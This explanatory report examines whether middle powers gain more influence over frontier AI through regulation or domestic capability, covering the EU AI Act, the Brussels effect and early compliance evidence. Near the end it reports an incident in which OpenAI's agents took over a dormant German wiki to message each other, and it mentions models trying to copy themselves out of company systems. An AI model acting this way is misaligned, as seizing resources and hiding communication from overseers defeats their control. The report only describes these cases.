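# Regulation or domestic frontier AI: how middle powers can gain influence

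## What are middle powers choosing between?

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Other countries use those models and face the same risks from them, but their governments have little influence over how those companies build and test them. These governments have two main ways to gain influence. They can write rules that foreign AI companies must meet to sell in their markets, as the European Union (EU) has done. Or they can fund computing power and domestic companies, so that their countries have AI of their own to fall back on and to bargain with. Most governments do some of each, and the disagreement is about how to divide scarce money and diplomatic goodwill between the two.

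Politicians increasingly call these countries "middle powers". Scholars of international relations have used the term for decades without agreeing on a definition, and writers on AI policy had taken it up by 2025. It became a political slogan in January 2026, when Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, spoke at the World Economic Forum. Carney (2026), in *Davos 2026*, argued that great powers had begun to use tariffs, finance and supply chains as weapons, and that a country which negotiates alone with a hegemon negotiates from weakness. He said middle powers should act together because "if we're not at the table, we're on the menu". Carney said in his one sentence on AI that Canada was working with like-minded democracies so that they would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers" (hyper-scalers are the giant cloud computing companies). Internationale Politik's *The Carney Doctrine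 Needs a Dose of Realism* (2026) called the speech the best account yet by a Western head of government of how middle powers can cope, though with reservations, as its title suggests.

### The basic terms

Carney did not list the middle powers. For AI, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts any jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but can affect how companies deploy models through its market, regional influence or rule-making. A rougher definition, from AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025), is the G20 without the United States and China. The EU, the United Kingdom, Canada and South Korea are middle powers under both definitions, while Kenya is one only under the first.

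A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary today. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds no agreed definition, and the main split is between definitions based on capability and those based on training computation. Capability is closer to what people care about, but legislators need something that a company can measure before release. California's Senate Bill 53 sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations. The EU's 2024 AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties.

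The tenfold difference affects how countries are classified. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues used outside estimates of the companies' computation and found that neither had crossed the Californian line by the end of July 2026, so France and Canada still count as middle powers. A European developer could well fall between the two lines, below the frontier but subject to the heavier European duties.

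*Compute* is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI, and by extension the chips and data centres that supply it. People measure a training run in operations, rented chip time in GPU-hours (a GPU is the type of processor that does most AI work), and the speed of a large machine in exaflops (10¹⁸ operations per second). A machine running continuously at one exaflop would reach the EU's threshold in about 116 days and California's in a little over three years.

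An *open-weight model* is one whose developer publishes the weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does. Anyone can download it and run it on their own machines, though some licences restrict its use, and no government can switch off a copy already in someone's data centre. Users of a closed model reach it through the developer's servers, and the developer can refuse them access, so open weights remove one kind of dependence. In a February 2026 study of middle powers, the London policy institute Chatham House prefers foreign open models to foreign closed ones but warns that open models can still leave a country dependent. The developer decides whether to release another version and whether to publish its weights.

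The harm to a country from losing access to the best AI models depends on how much better they are than the cheap or open alternatives. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) calls this gap the "frontier premium". When it is small, a country that loses access loses little.

"Sovereign AI" is the loosest of these terms. A workable core definition is AI that a state can keep using and controlling even if a foreign government or supplier objects. Authors disagree about how much of the supply chain that requires. *Sovereign AI* (2025) divides the subject into data, compute, models and norms. South Korea's lead strategist has called for "full-stack" sovereignty, in which no critical part of the system depends on a foreign company or government. The British government's plan is much less strict, with three tiers of compute: what the state owns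 or allocates, what private companies own on British soil, and what foreign partners provide abroad. The South Korean version is probably out of reach for almost everyone. Minerals, chips, energy, cloud services and models each have bottlenecks in different countries, and *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, concludes that no middle power can match the United States or China across all of them.

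### Where the developers, chips and money are

American organisations produced 50 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese organisations 30, South Korean organisations five, and British, French and Canadian organisations one each, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). These counts overstate how many countries are near the frontier, because the research group Epoch AI, which selects the models manually, includes some for their historical importance or citations rather than their capability. Epoch AI also adds models to the list later. South Korea's science ministry now cites eight Korean models for 2025, compared with 59 American and 35 Chinese.

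Chip supply is even more concentrated, in both fabrication and design. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and chips from the American company Nvidia account for over 60% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves less than a fifth for everyone else. That share overstates how much compute those other countries control, because a data centre in Europe may belong to an American company. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024.

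Capital follows the same pattern. Private investment in AI in 2025 came to nearly $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though the Chinese figure omits much of the money that the state directs. The five American companies just named together expect more than $700 billion in capital spending in 2026, much of it for AI. National programmes of a few billion dollars are small by comparison, and Brookings doubts that scattered efforts of this size will change any country's strategic position.

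### The two routes as causal chains

The regulatory route relies on a market that companies want to sell in. A government sets rules for how developers must test, document or secure their models, and makes compliance a condition of selling there. Developers that want to keep those customers change their conduct. They may then apply the strict rules everywhere if running one version of a product is cheaper than running two. Other governments may also copy the rules into their own law. The first outcome is called the *de facto* "Brussels effect", after the seat of the EU's institutions, and the second is called the *de jure* Brussels effect.

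Each link depends on the one before it, and any of them can fail. A company can delay a product, keep it out of the regulated market, or comply only there. For example, it could give European customers detailed documentation and everyone else the same model with thin documentation, which would change little outside Europe. Schwab and colleagues report a dispute over how easily companies can limit compliance to one market. Sceptics say this is easy for AI because the expensive part, the trained model, need not change. Their opponents answer that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, so a separate European version would be costly. Schwab and colleagues also cite a political doubt from the policy analyst Anton Leicht, that enforcement against American developers is fragile when Washington treats control over its AI industry as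 a strategic matter.

On the capability route, a government spends public money on compute and companies so that the country can train and run good models, which in turn give it bargaining power. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe falling behind in AI, makes a strong version of this argument, claiming that the compute a country or continent controls increasingly determines whether it can build advanced systems, deploy them widely, earn the gains and keep geopolitical leverage. A government whose hospitals and ministries could switch to a domestic model can turn down bad terms from a foreign supplier, and one whose companies make something others need can ask for something in return.

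Building domestic frontier AI can also fail to bring influence. Money for compute mostly buys American chips. Foreign companies can buy successful domestic ones, as Google did when it bought the London laboratory DeepMind for around $500 million in 2014. And a threat to switch to a domestic model is only credible if the model is close enough to the frontier to work as a substitute. How close is hard to define, because it depends on the task and on the frontier premium at the time. A tax office can probably accept an older model more easily than a cyber defence agency can. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), which treats frontier AI as part of national cyber defence, argues that building sovereign capability is only partly feasible for all but a handful of states.

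Regulation costs a government little, but its force depends on how much foreign companies value the market. Domestic capability costs a great deal and takes years to build, but it leaves the country with some capability of its own if foreign companies leave. This difference is the reason for the bluntest criticism of the EU in the Brookings analysis, that regulation without independent capability is "dependence management". According to the same analysis, however, access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave, so the phrase does not imply that rules do nothing.

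### Three aims that the debate runs together

People who argue about the two routes often want different things from them. One aim is influence over how companies build and test frontier models, which matters most to those who worry about accidents and misuse. Another is secure access to these models, so that businesses and public services do not lose a tool they rely on. The third is to keep profits, wages and tax revenue from AI that would otherwise go abroad.

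The EU's AI Act is an attempt to gain influence through regulation. Among the twenty jurisdictions in the study by Schwab and colleagues, only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. But the Act sets conditions for selling in Europe without requiring anyone to sell there. When the US government ordered the American developer Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreigners from its newest models, the Act gave European customers no legal right to keep using them.

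A country can also give up income to secure access. Some in Europe argue that the continent must keep its access to the best American models, and should offer the large cloud companies energy and easier building permits to do so. Caffarra (2026), in *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, objects that advocates of this bargain seem willing to give "pretty much anything". Even if the bargain did secure access, much of the revenue from the models would still go to the United States.

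Japan's Noetra project, by contrast, may well earn money for Japan without making the country's supply of compute any safer. Forty-four companies and organisations have invested in it to build models for robots, factories and logistics. Japanese manufacturers have their own data and customers in these fields and could expect to keep much of the return. But the project's planned computing cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which Brookings points out leaves it exposed to US jurisdiction.

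### Three starting positions

The EU's main asset is its market. Its public authorities alone buy about €2 trillion of goods, works and services a year, some 13.6% of the bloc's economic output, and few companies would willingly give up European customers. That makes regulation a natural first choice. The EU is less well placed to build frontier AI. Member states compete to host data centres and over whose company will be the champion. Mistral, the EU's best-known developer, relies on Nvidia hardware and on financing and customers from Microsoft. The dependence is partly mutual, since the American chip industry could not work without European lithography machines and optics, but most of Europe's cloud computing still runs on American providers.

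Since leaving the EU, the United Kingdom has had a much smaller market to regulate, so a developer that found British rules too onerous would lose less by staying away. The country is strong in research and talent but has had trouble keeping the results. According to Chatham House, the sale of DeepMind set off a steady movement of AI specialists to the United States and out of British universities. Private AI investment in the UK was $4.5 billion in 2024, less than a twentieth of the American figure. Chatham House also suggests that a single British-founded frontier laboratory could transform the country's prospects, which helps explain why British governments are tempted to pursue domestic frontier AI despite the poor odds.

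Canada has an even smaller market and borders the United States, the country it depends on. Much of modern AI began in Canadian universities, with the work of Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto and Yoshua Bengio in Montréal. American companies then turned it into products by buying Canadian ventures and hiring Canadian-trained researchers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* describes how the government first leaned towards the European model, introducing a broad AI bill in 2022 that lapsed in January 2025. Its strategy of June 2026, AI for All, came during a trade war with the United States and puts more weight on Canadian-controlled infrastructure and domestic firms. Meta has committed C$13 billion to one data centre in Alberta, far more than the C$2 billion the federal government has committed to compute.

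Canada can offer energy, critical minerals, large pension funds and a willingness to form coalitions. Part of Carney's argument at Davos was that investing in resilience together costs countries less than each building its own fortress. On 30 October 2026, he and the EU's leaders launched an "Alliance for the Future" at a summit in Montréal. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026) presents the alliance as a way to greater affordability, opportunity and sovereignty.

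## How can one market's rules change what foreign AI companies do?

Well before any government tried to regulate AI, lawyers noticed that European rules could change how companies behaved abroad. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect. In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), she argued that the EU had come to set standards for much of global commerce, from competition and privacy to health and the environment, without needing a treaty or other countries' cooperation.

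Bradford's explanation is commercial: one set of practices is often cheaper to run than two, so companies tend to apply the strictest rules they face worldwide. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, set out five conditions for this to happen:

- *Market size.* The jurisdiction's consumer market is so large and wealthy that few global companies can afford to stay out of it.
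- *Regulatory capacity.* It has institutions with the expertise and legal powers to write detailed rules and enforce them.
- *Strict rules.* Its politicians are willing to use those institutions to demand more than other jurisdictions do.
- *Targets that cannot move away.* The rules apply to something that stays put. Investors can shift their capital to another country when financial rules become a burden, but consumers rarely emigrate to avoid a product standard.
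- *Products that are costly to split by region.* Companies find it better to follow one standard worldwide than to exploit laxer rules elsewhere.

All five conditions must be met at once. The United States has had the market and the institutions for decades, but from the early 1990s it was rarely willing to adopt strict rules, and Bradford thought in 2021 that only the EU met all five. Checking whether the conditions hold for frontier models starts with what the EU requires of the companies that build them.

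### What the AI Act requires of model developers

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted systems by intended use, such as hiring, border control or medical devices. This worked badly for models without a specific intended use. As Almada and Radu (2024) explain in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, a company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's language model may be unable to change that model. EU legislators therefore added separate rules for the developers of general-purpose models.

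*Article 53*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, sets four basic duties for every such developer. It must keep technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting rights holders' opt-outs from data mining. It must publish a summary of the content it used for training. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights public, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

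The systemic risk category is meant for the most capable models. Article 51 defines it by "high impact capabilities" and presumes that a model above the threshold of 10²⁵ operations has them. According to the Act's recitals, the count includes the main training run as well as the computation used to generate synthetic data and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further to adapt or improve it. A developer should notify the AI Office within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that a planned model will cross it. Developers can usually tell in advance, according to Recital 112, because they have to allocate the computing power before they start. The Commission can also decide to place a model in the category, even if the model is below the threshold.

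Article 55 adds four duties for developers of these models. They must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it do harm. They must assess and reduce systemic risks to the EU, including those that arise during development. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

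A developer could not tell from these few lines how much testing is enough. A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives the details. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. A developer that signs the safety and security chapter commits to writing down how it will identify severe risks and how much risk it will accept, and to reporting to the AI Office on each model it releases.

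Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still meet the duties behind it and show the Commission by other adequate means that they comply. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that the Commission has promised signatories greater trust and told other developers to expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones. Most large American developers signed, but Meta did not.

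The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The AI Office can now demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under Article 92, it can ask for access to the model through programming interfaces or to the source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a developer to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before that, it can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer and make any resulting promises legally binding. Christoph compares this to how the Commission settles competition cases.

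Article 101 caps fines at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The same cap applies to a developer that withholds information or refuses access to a model. The Commission must give the company a hearing before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

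### Do the conditions hold for frontier models?

The EU's market is probably large enough for its rules to change what foreign AI companies do. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), a study of how far the AI Act might spread, estimates that the EU has at least 15% of the world AI market and cites other estimates of 20% and 22%. These figures are rough and date from 2021 and 2022, before chatbots became a mass product. Market structure also helps the EU, because only a handful of companies develop models with systemic risk, and each can spread the fixed cost of compliance over large European revenues. If the industry were regional, European rules would not spread, however large the market. The study contrasts the EU's chemicals regulation, which global chemical companies carried abroad, with its rules for metals, which had no such effect because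 most metal producers sell close to home.

Regulatory capacity is more doubtful. The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models. On paper, this is stronger than the arrangement for the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which authorities in 27 countries enforce with uneven resources and enthusiasm. But Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and the pool of qualified independent evaluators as even smaller. The policy group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for this work by 2030. If the AI Office cannot tell a thorough evaluation from a superficial one, a developer could satisfy it with a superficial one, and extending that practice to other markets would achieve little.

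The EU AI Act's rules look strict enough, since they only need to require something that other jurisdictions do not. Almada and Radu judged in February 2024 that the duties for models with systemic risk met this test, but that the Act's thin requirements for low-risk systems did not. Schwab and colleagues' finding that the EU is the only one of twenty middle powers to legally require evaluation supports the view that the rules are strict enough. California's law complicates matters, because an EU rule does not change what a developer does if the law at home already requires the same thing.

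European customers will not move away, and a developer cannot avoid the Act by serving them from abroad. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the rules also apply to models that developers build into larger systems or use internally to provide a service to others. Almada and Radu add that the provider of an ordinary AI system can sometimes declare that its own product is not high-risk, but the developer of a frontier model has much less say over its classification, which depends on the computation threshold or a decision by the Commission.

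Developers are much more mobile than their customers. A company that serves Europe over the internet from American data centres would lose little besides revenue by leaving, or it could launch in Europe six months late. Siegmann and Anderljung considered such delays a more realistic danger than customers leaving. So this condition is only half met, and the threat of departure has to be weighed against the value of the market.

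### Comply everywhere, split the product or withdraw

Siegmann and Anderljung made Bradford's last condition more precise. They analyse the *de facto* effect, on companies, separately from the *de jure* effect, on other governments' laws, and trace the first to two decisions. A company decides whether to stay in the EU, and if it stays, whether to sell the compliant product elsewhere too. In simplified form, it sells one version worldwide when

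*sales abroad of the compliant version − running cost of compliance abroad*

is greater than

*sales abroad of a non-compliant version − cost of keeping up a second version.*

The one-off cost of learning to comply doesn't affect a company's decision about what to sell in Brazil or Japan, because the company has already paid it to stay in Europe.

In an invented example, a developer earns a margin of €2 billion a year in the EU before compliance costs. Following the EU's rules worldwide would cost it €150 million a year, including any sales lost elsewhere because customers preferred the old product. Building and maintaining a separate EU version would cost €400 million. The table shows the yearly gain from each option compared with leaving the market, in millions of euros.

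| Situation | Comply everywhere | Separate version | Withdraw | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, margin of 2,000 | 1,850 | 1,600 | 0 | Comply everywhere |
| EU, but an EU-only switch costs 20 | 1,850 | 1,980 | 0 | Split |
| Small market, margin of 100, original costs | −50 | −300 | 0 | Withdraw |
| Small market copying rules the developer already follows worldwide | about 100 | not needed | 0 | Comply |

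In the first case, the developer changes its conduct everywhere, so people in countries with no AI law also benefit. In the second, it installs the switch for €20 million, and only Europeans notice a difference. In the third, it leaves the European market.

The €2 billion margin keeps the developer in Europe, but whether it offers one version or two depends only on whether the €150 million cost of complying worldwide is more or less than the cost of a split. So the EU cannot assume that its rules will spread just because no company wants to leave. A large margin does leave room for stricter rules. The EU could make worldwide compliance cost almost €400 million before this developer preferred to split, while a country with a €100 million market would lose the developer at any cost above €100 million.

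A developer could also stay and break the rules. Suppose its worldwide turnover is €30 billion, so the largest possible fine is €900 million, and breaking the rules saves it €150 million a year. If it cared only about money and expected either the maximum fine or none, it would take the risk whenever it thought the yearly chance of a fine was below one in six. Actual fines may be well under the maximum, which makes breaking the rules more attractive, but the Commission can also take a model off the market, which makes it less attractive. The decision still depends on the chance of getting caught, and therefore on those few staff in Brussels.

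According to Bradford, a company may keep a single version of its product to protect its reputation as well as to save on engineering costs, since it may not want customers elsewhere to learn that it takes less care of them than of Europeans. That could embarrass a frontier developer, particularly among its own employees. Siegmann and Anderljung thought AI companies were unusually exposed to such criticism, because the press is eager to report it and staff at large technology companies have organised protests before. This effect is hard to quantify, and it probably matters more for safety testing than for paperwork.

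### Why duties on training should spread more readily than duties on deployment

The cost of making separate versions of a model for Europe and for other markets depends mostly on how early in development the versions have to diverge. Siegmann and Anderljung call this point the "fork". Developers choose a design, gather data, train the model, fine-tune it, test it and connect it to an interface that customers can use. If a European rule affects the choice of training data, a company that wants two versions has to train two models. The European Commission estimates that training a single model at the 10²⁵ threshold costs tens of millions of euros. The company would then have to test, secure and update both models.

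Changing a finished product for just one market can cost a company almost nothing. When driver-assistance rules in Europe became stricter, Tesla cut back Autopilot there with a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. An AI company required to tell people that they are talking to a machine can just as easily show the notice only to users with European IP addresses.

Duties on training and testing should therefore spread more readily than duties on deployment. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models include both kinds, so some of them should spread more readily than others.

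To follow copyright rules in only one market, a developer would have to split its model into separate versions early, at the training stage. If it leaves out works whose owners have opted out, it would have to train again to include them for customers in other regions. Cybersecurity is even harder to divide by region. The same weights may serve customers in Paris and Chicago, in which case a developer that secures only its European data centres leaves the European model open to theft from the American ones.

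Evaluation should spread for a slightly different reason. A developer that tests a model for European purposes learns about the same model that everyone else uses. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that a company which finds a fault this way may feel obliged to fix it worldwide, especially if an American court could later ask why it had not. More speculatively, they suggest that some companies might instead deliberately separate their products and risk teams, so that a problem found in Europe would not count as knowledge of a problem elsewhere.

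Once a company has written documentation for one market, it can easily share it elsewhere or withhold it. Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to offer it everywhere, since some customers would like to have it and few would object. That is plausible for a guide to a model's limitations, but less so for a confidential account of the model's training, which the developer might prefer to show nobody. Incident reports go to European authorities and need not reach anyone else.

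The duty to reduce systemic risks has the least predictable effects, because developers can comply in ways that change the model to different degrees. One developer might remove dangerous biological material from its training data, which changes the model permanently. Another might leave the model unchanged and filter its answers, using a filter it could switch off outside Europe. Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over how easily companies can confine compliance to one market. That dispute is largely about which of these methods developers will use. In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung regarded it as an open empirical question how much fine-tuning and filtering could achieve. The more these techniques can achieve, the less Europe's rules will benefit people elsewhere.

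Regulators who want their rules to spread therefore have a reason to target training and testing. For a small country, this is risky because developers may leave instead of complying. In the invented market with a €100 million margin, a developer that could comply with a €20 million switch would stay and keep €80 million. If the rule required changes to the model itself, at the original costs, the developer would leave.

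### What the 2022 study predicted

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecasts in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT and while the Act was still a draft. They were most confident of an effect outside Europe for medical devices, because manufacturers tend to sell one device worldwide and any change that forced them to repeat their clinical studies would be very expensive. They expected little effect where the market is regional, as with credit scoring or government uses of AI. They also expected little from outright bans, because a company can stop selling a product in Europe and carry on elsewhere.

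They thought a *de facto* effect was likely in some cases for general-purpose models, depending on whether the final Act covered such models (it does), how large the market for high-risk uses became, and whether compliance required developers to create separate versions early in development. Almada and Radu, who reapplied Bradford's conditions after legislators had agreed on a text, also expected a limited effect, but thought the rules for models with systemic risk were among the most likely to spread. They added that most AI companies build on a few large models. A small firm cannot make its own European version of a model it rents, so the large developer's decisions carry over to its customers' products.

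Siegmann and Anderljung also expected other governments to copy parts of the Act, through any of four channels. A government may think the law is a good blueprint. The EU may promote its approach in standards bodies and negotiations. It may also attach conditions to trade, although they thought this implausible for AI. Or companies that already comply worldwide may lobby for similar laws at home, so that local competitors bear the same costs. This last channel links the two kinds of diffusion, but Siegmann and Anderljung could find only one EU measure that had demonstrably spread this way, a voluntary scheme for environmental management.

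They thought the EU's rules were most likely to be copied by countries that trade heavily with the EU and have no large AI companies of their own to object. They considered copying plausible in China, at least for rules on private companies, and in American states such as California, but much less likely at the US federal level.

For Britain, Canada or South Korea, the last row of the table matters most. Once a developer follows a rule worldwide, another country can write the same rule into its own law at almost no extra cost to the developer, so there is almost no risk of driving it away. New Zealand has done something similar with ordinary products by accepting the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets its safety rules. The copying country gains a legal right to documents and tests that developers have already produced, and some protection if the EU later relaxes its own law, but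 it gains little influence over what the rule requires. If it adds a demand of its own, developers will again weigh the cost of complying against the revenue from a small market.

### Exporting mistakes

If European rules spread, their flaws spread too. Almada and Radu call this the "Brussels side-effect" and trace it to the EU's limited powers. The EU has no general authority to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based the AI Act on its authority over the single market and borrowed the methods of product safety law. Product safety law defines risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. This works for a machine that may injure its operator, but not for harms that nobody can quantify or that build up from many small acts, as some violations of rights do. Companies around the world might treat compliance with the Act as proof that they have dealt with such harms, and governments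 with few technical experts might copy the whole Act.

This criticism applies less to frontier models than to software for welfare offices, for example, because accidents, misuse and theft are closer to what product safety law was designed for. But rules for frontier models have their own design problem, because they use a computation threshold as a stand-in for capability, and developers are learning to get more capability from the same amount of computation. If the threshold is too high, the rules miss dangerous models, and if it is too low, a small regulator has to deal with many ordinary ones. Any country that adopts the 10²⁵ threshold will also have this problem.

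Defenders of the Act can reply that the EU can correct such mistakes. Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, and in the meantime the Commission can designate individual models to cover some of the gaps. The legislative process also removes some errors before they do harm. The Commission's 2021 draft required the data for high-risk systems to be "free of errors and complete", which is nearly impossible. After companies objected, the French presidency of the EU Council proposed in 2022 that developers should meet this standard only as far as possible. Bradford argues more generally that European rules are usually well thought out and come from a proper legislative process. Almada and Radu accept that other governments are free to add protections that the EU lacks the power to enact.

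The reply is stronger on numbers than on structure, because the Commission can change the threshold without a new law but cannot change the Act's basis in product safety. Corrections also reach some places faster than others. A company that follows EU rules worldwide will follow the amended rules too, but a foreign parliament that has copied the old threshold into law has to vote again. It could avoid this by having its law refer to the EU's current threshold, but then the Commission would decide which models that law covers.

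## Have the EU's AI rules changed conduct outside Europe?

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, so there is a little over a year of evidence on how companies and governments elsewhere have responded. Most of this evidence concerns what companies have signed or written. Outsiders know far less about changes in how developers train, test and guard their models, because the code of practice has them send the relevant documents to the AI Office and rarely requires them to publish anything.

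### Who signed the code of practice

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies had signed the code by 1 August 2025, the day before the duties took effect. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. Many of the smaller signatories have no model with systemic risk, so signing the safety and security chapter required little of them.

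Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and Meta signed none of it. No Chinese developer is on the list of signatories.

Most of the big American developers accepted a European document as the standard for their safety work, which is a modest success for the EU. But signing promised them less paperwork and more legal certainty in meeting duties they had whether or not they signed.

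### How much would they have done anyway?

The EU's code seems to have codified what AI companies already did at least as much as it changed their conduct. In May 2024, more than a year before the code appeared, leading AI companies made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. Twelve of them later published safety frameworks, which explain how a developer will look for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, cites a 2025 Oxford study that compared several of these frameworks with the code's safety measures and found a great deal of alignment.

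Existing practice was weak, however, which left the EU room to improve it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The scores were low, and many commitments were too vague for a reader to predict what the company would do or check whether it had kept them. This study and the Oxford one each cover a single point in time, so they can't show what signing the code changed.

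The code does go beyond what most companies had promised. According to a comparison of frontier AI laws by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates models, a signatory should bring in independent evaluators for each new frontier model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe enough. The evaluators should get adequate access, with at least twenty business days recommended. The signatory must also set a security goal that covers at least non-state outside attackers and insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems. Its report to the AI Office on each model must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable.

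If companies do these things, people outside Europe who use the same models benefit too. But the code requires signatories to publish a summary of their framework or model report only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it, so when an American company tightens its published framework, outsiders can't easily tell whether EU or Californian rules are the reason. One clue would be a new section on large-scale manipulation of people, a risk that the code lists and the American state laws leave out.

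Incident reports are easier to attribute to the EU's rules. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed one about a dormant German wiki, which the company's agents had taken over and used to pass messages to each other. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the takeover happened in the spring and that the Commission would not say when the report arrived, although the Act requires such reports without undue delay. California's law might not have required a report, since it covers incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, along with some kinds of deception by a model. So the EU's rules probably changed what OpenAI told a government, though the report may have been late.

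Summaries of training data are the best public test of compliance, because they take little effort to produce and anyone can check for them. Compliance has been poor. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* describes three signatories of the code that released new models without the summary. Early in 2026, Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI that used the Commission's template. By the middle of the year, according to the blogger Maynard, the notable companies without summaries were Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, which suggests that OpenAI and Google had begun to comply.

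Maynard's explanation is mostly about timing, since models already on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. That later deadline doesn't apply to newer models, yet some of them, including Anthropic's then-flagship Fable 5, had only a paragraph about their data. During the year when the Commission could not impose fines, leading developers accepted duties close to their existing practice but were slow to meet one that required something new.

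### Companies that mention the Act

The broadest data on company behaviour come from a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies, published in July 2026. Of the firms that cited the AI Act in their disclosures, 47% had their headquarters outside the EU, which the Foundation called evidence of a Brussels effect. It said the effect was "not yet broad-based" and was strongest where companies had most to gain commercially from following the Act.

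The 47% is a share of a small group. Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* reports that only 13% of the companies had any formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those cited the Act. That is about 205 companies, of which about 96, or 3% of the sample, were based outside the EU. American firms were the largest national group among those 96, at 35%, or around 34 companies.

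Hajdari's article opens by saying that these foreign companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but the Act also binds companies based outside the EU if their AI systems or output reach people there. A company that cites the Act may therefore be complying only in its European business and treating customers elsewhere as before. The Brussels Times opinion piece *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* takes the Foundation's figures as a sign of revival, but its author concedes that "influence is not the same as impact" and notes that some American firms responded to earlier EU technology laws by redesigning only their European services.

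Citing the Act in an annual report takes little effort, and the Foundation's other findings suggest that practice lags well behind. Only 12.4% of the companies had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those had not worked out how to do it. Even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four checked whether their AI could harm employees' rights. Foreign companies that cited the Act did better than EU companies on board oversight and on openness about data, but this may only be because large, well-organised multinationals are more likely to cite foreign laws.

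Also, most of these companies use AI rather than develop frontier models. Their disclosures could at best show that the Act's rules for hiring or credit systems are spreading. They provide little evidence about whether anyone tests frontier models differently.

### Models that Europe got late or not at all

A developer can also respond to strict rules by delaying or withholding its product. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States.

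That makes 68 cases across the two markets. GovAI used public sources to judge the most likely main cause of each, and tentatively attributed 56 to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for European languages. The main regulatory obstacle was data protection law, especially on training with personal data. It affected models that handle images, audio or live video more often than it affected text models.

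GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed the release of frontier AI in Europe. But its data cover only ten months in which the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied, and end before enforcement began. Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, reports the researchers' warning that enforcement could still create barriers. The study is therefore good evidence that the Act had not already driven models out of Europe, but little help in predicting what will happen once developers face fines.

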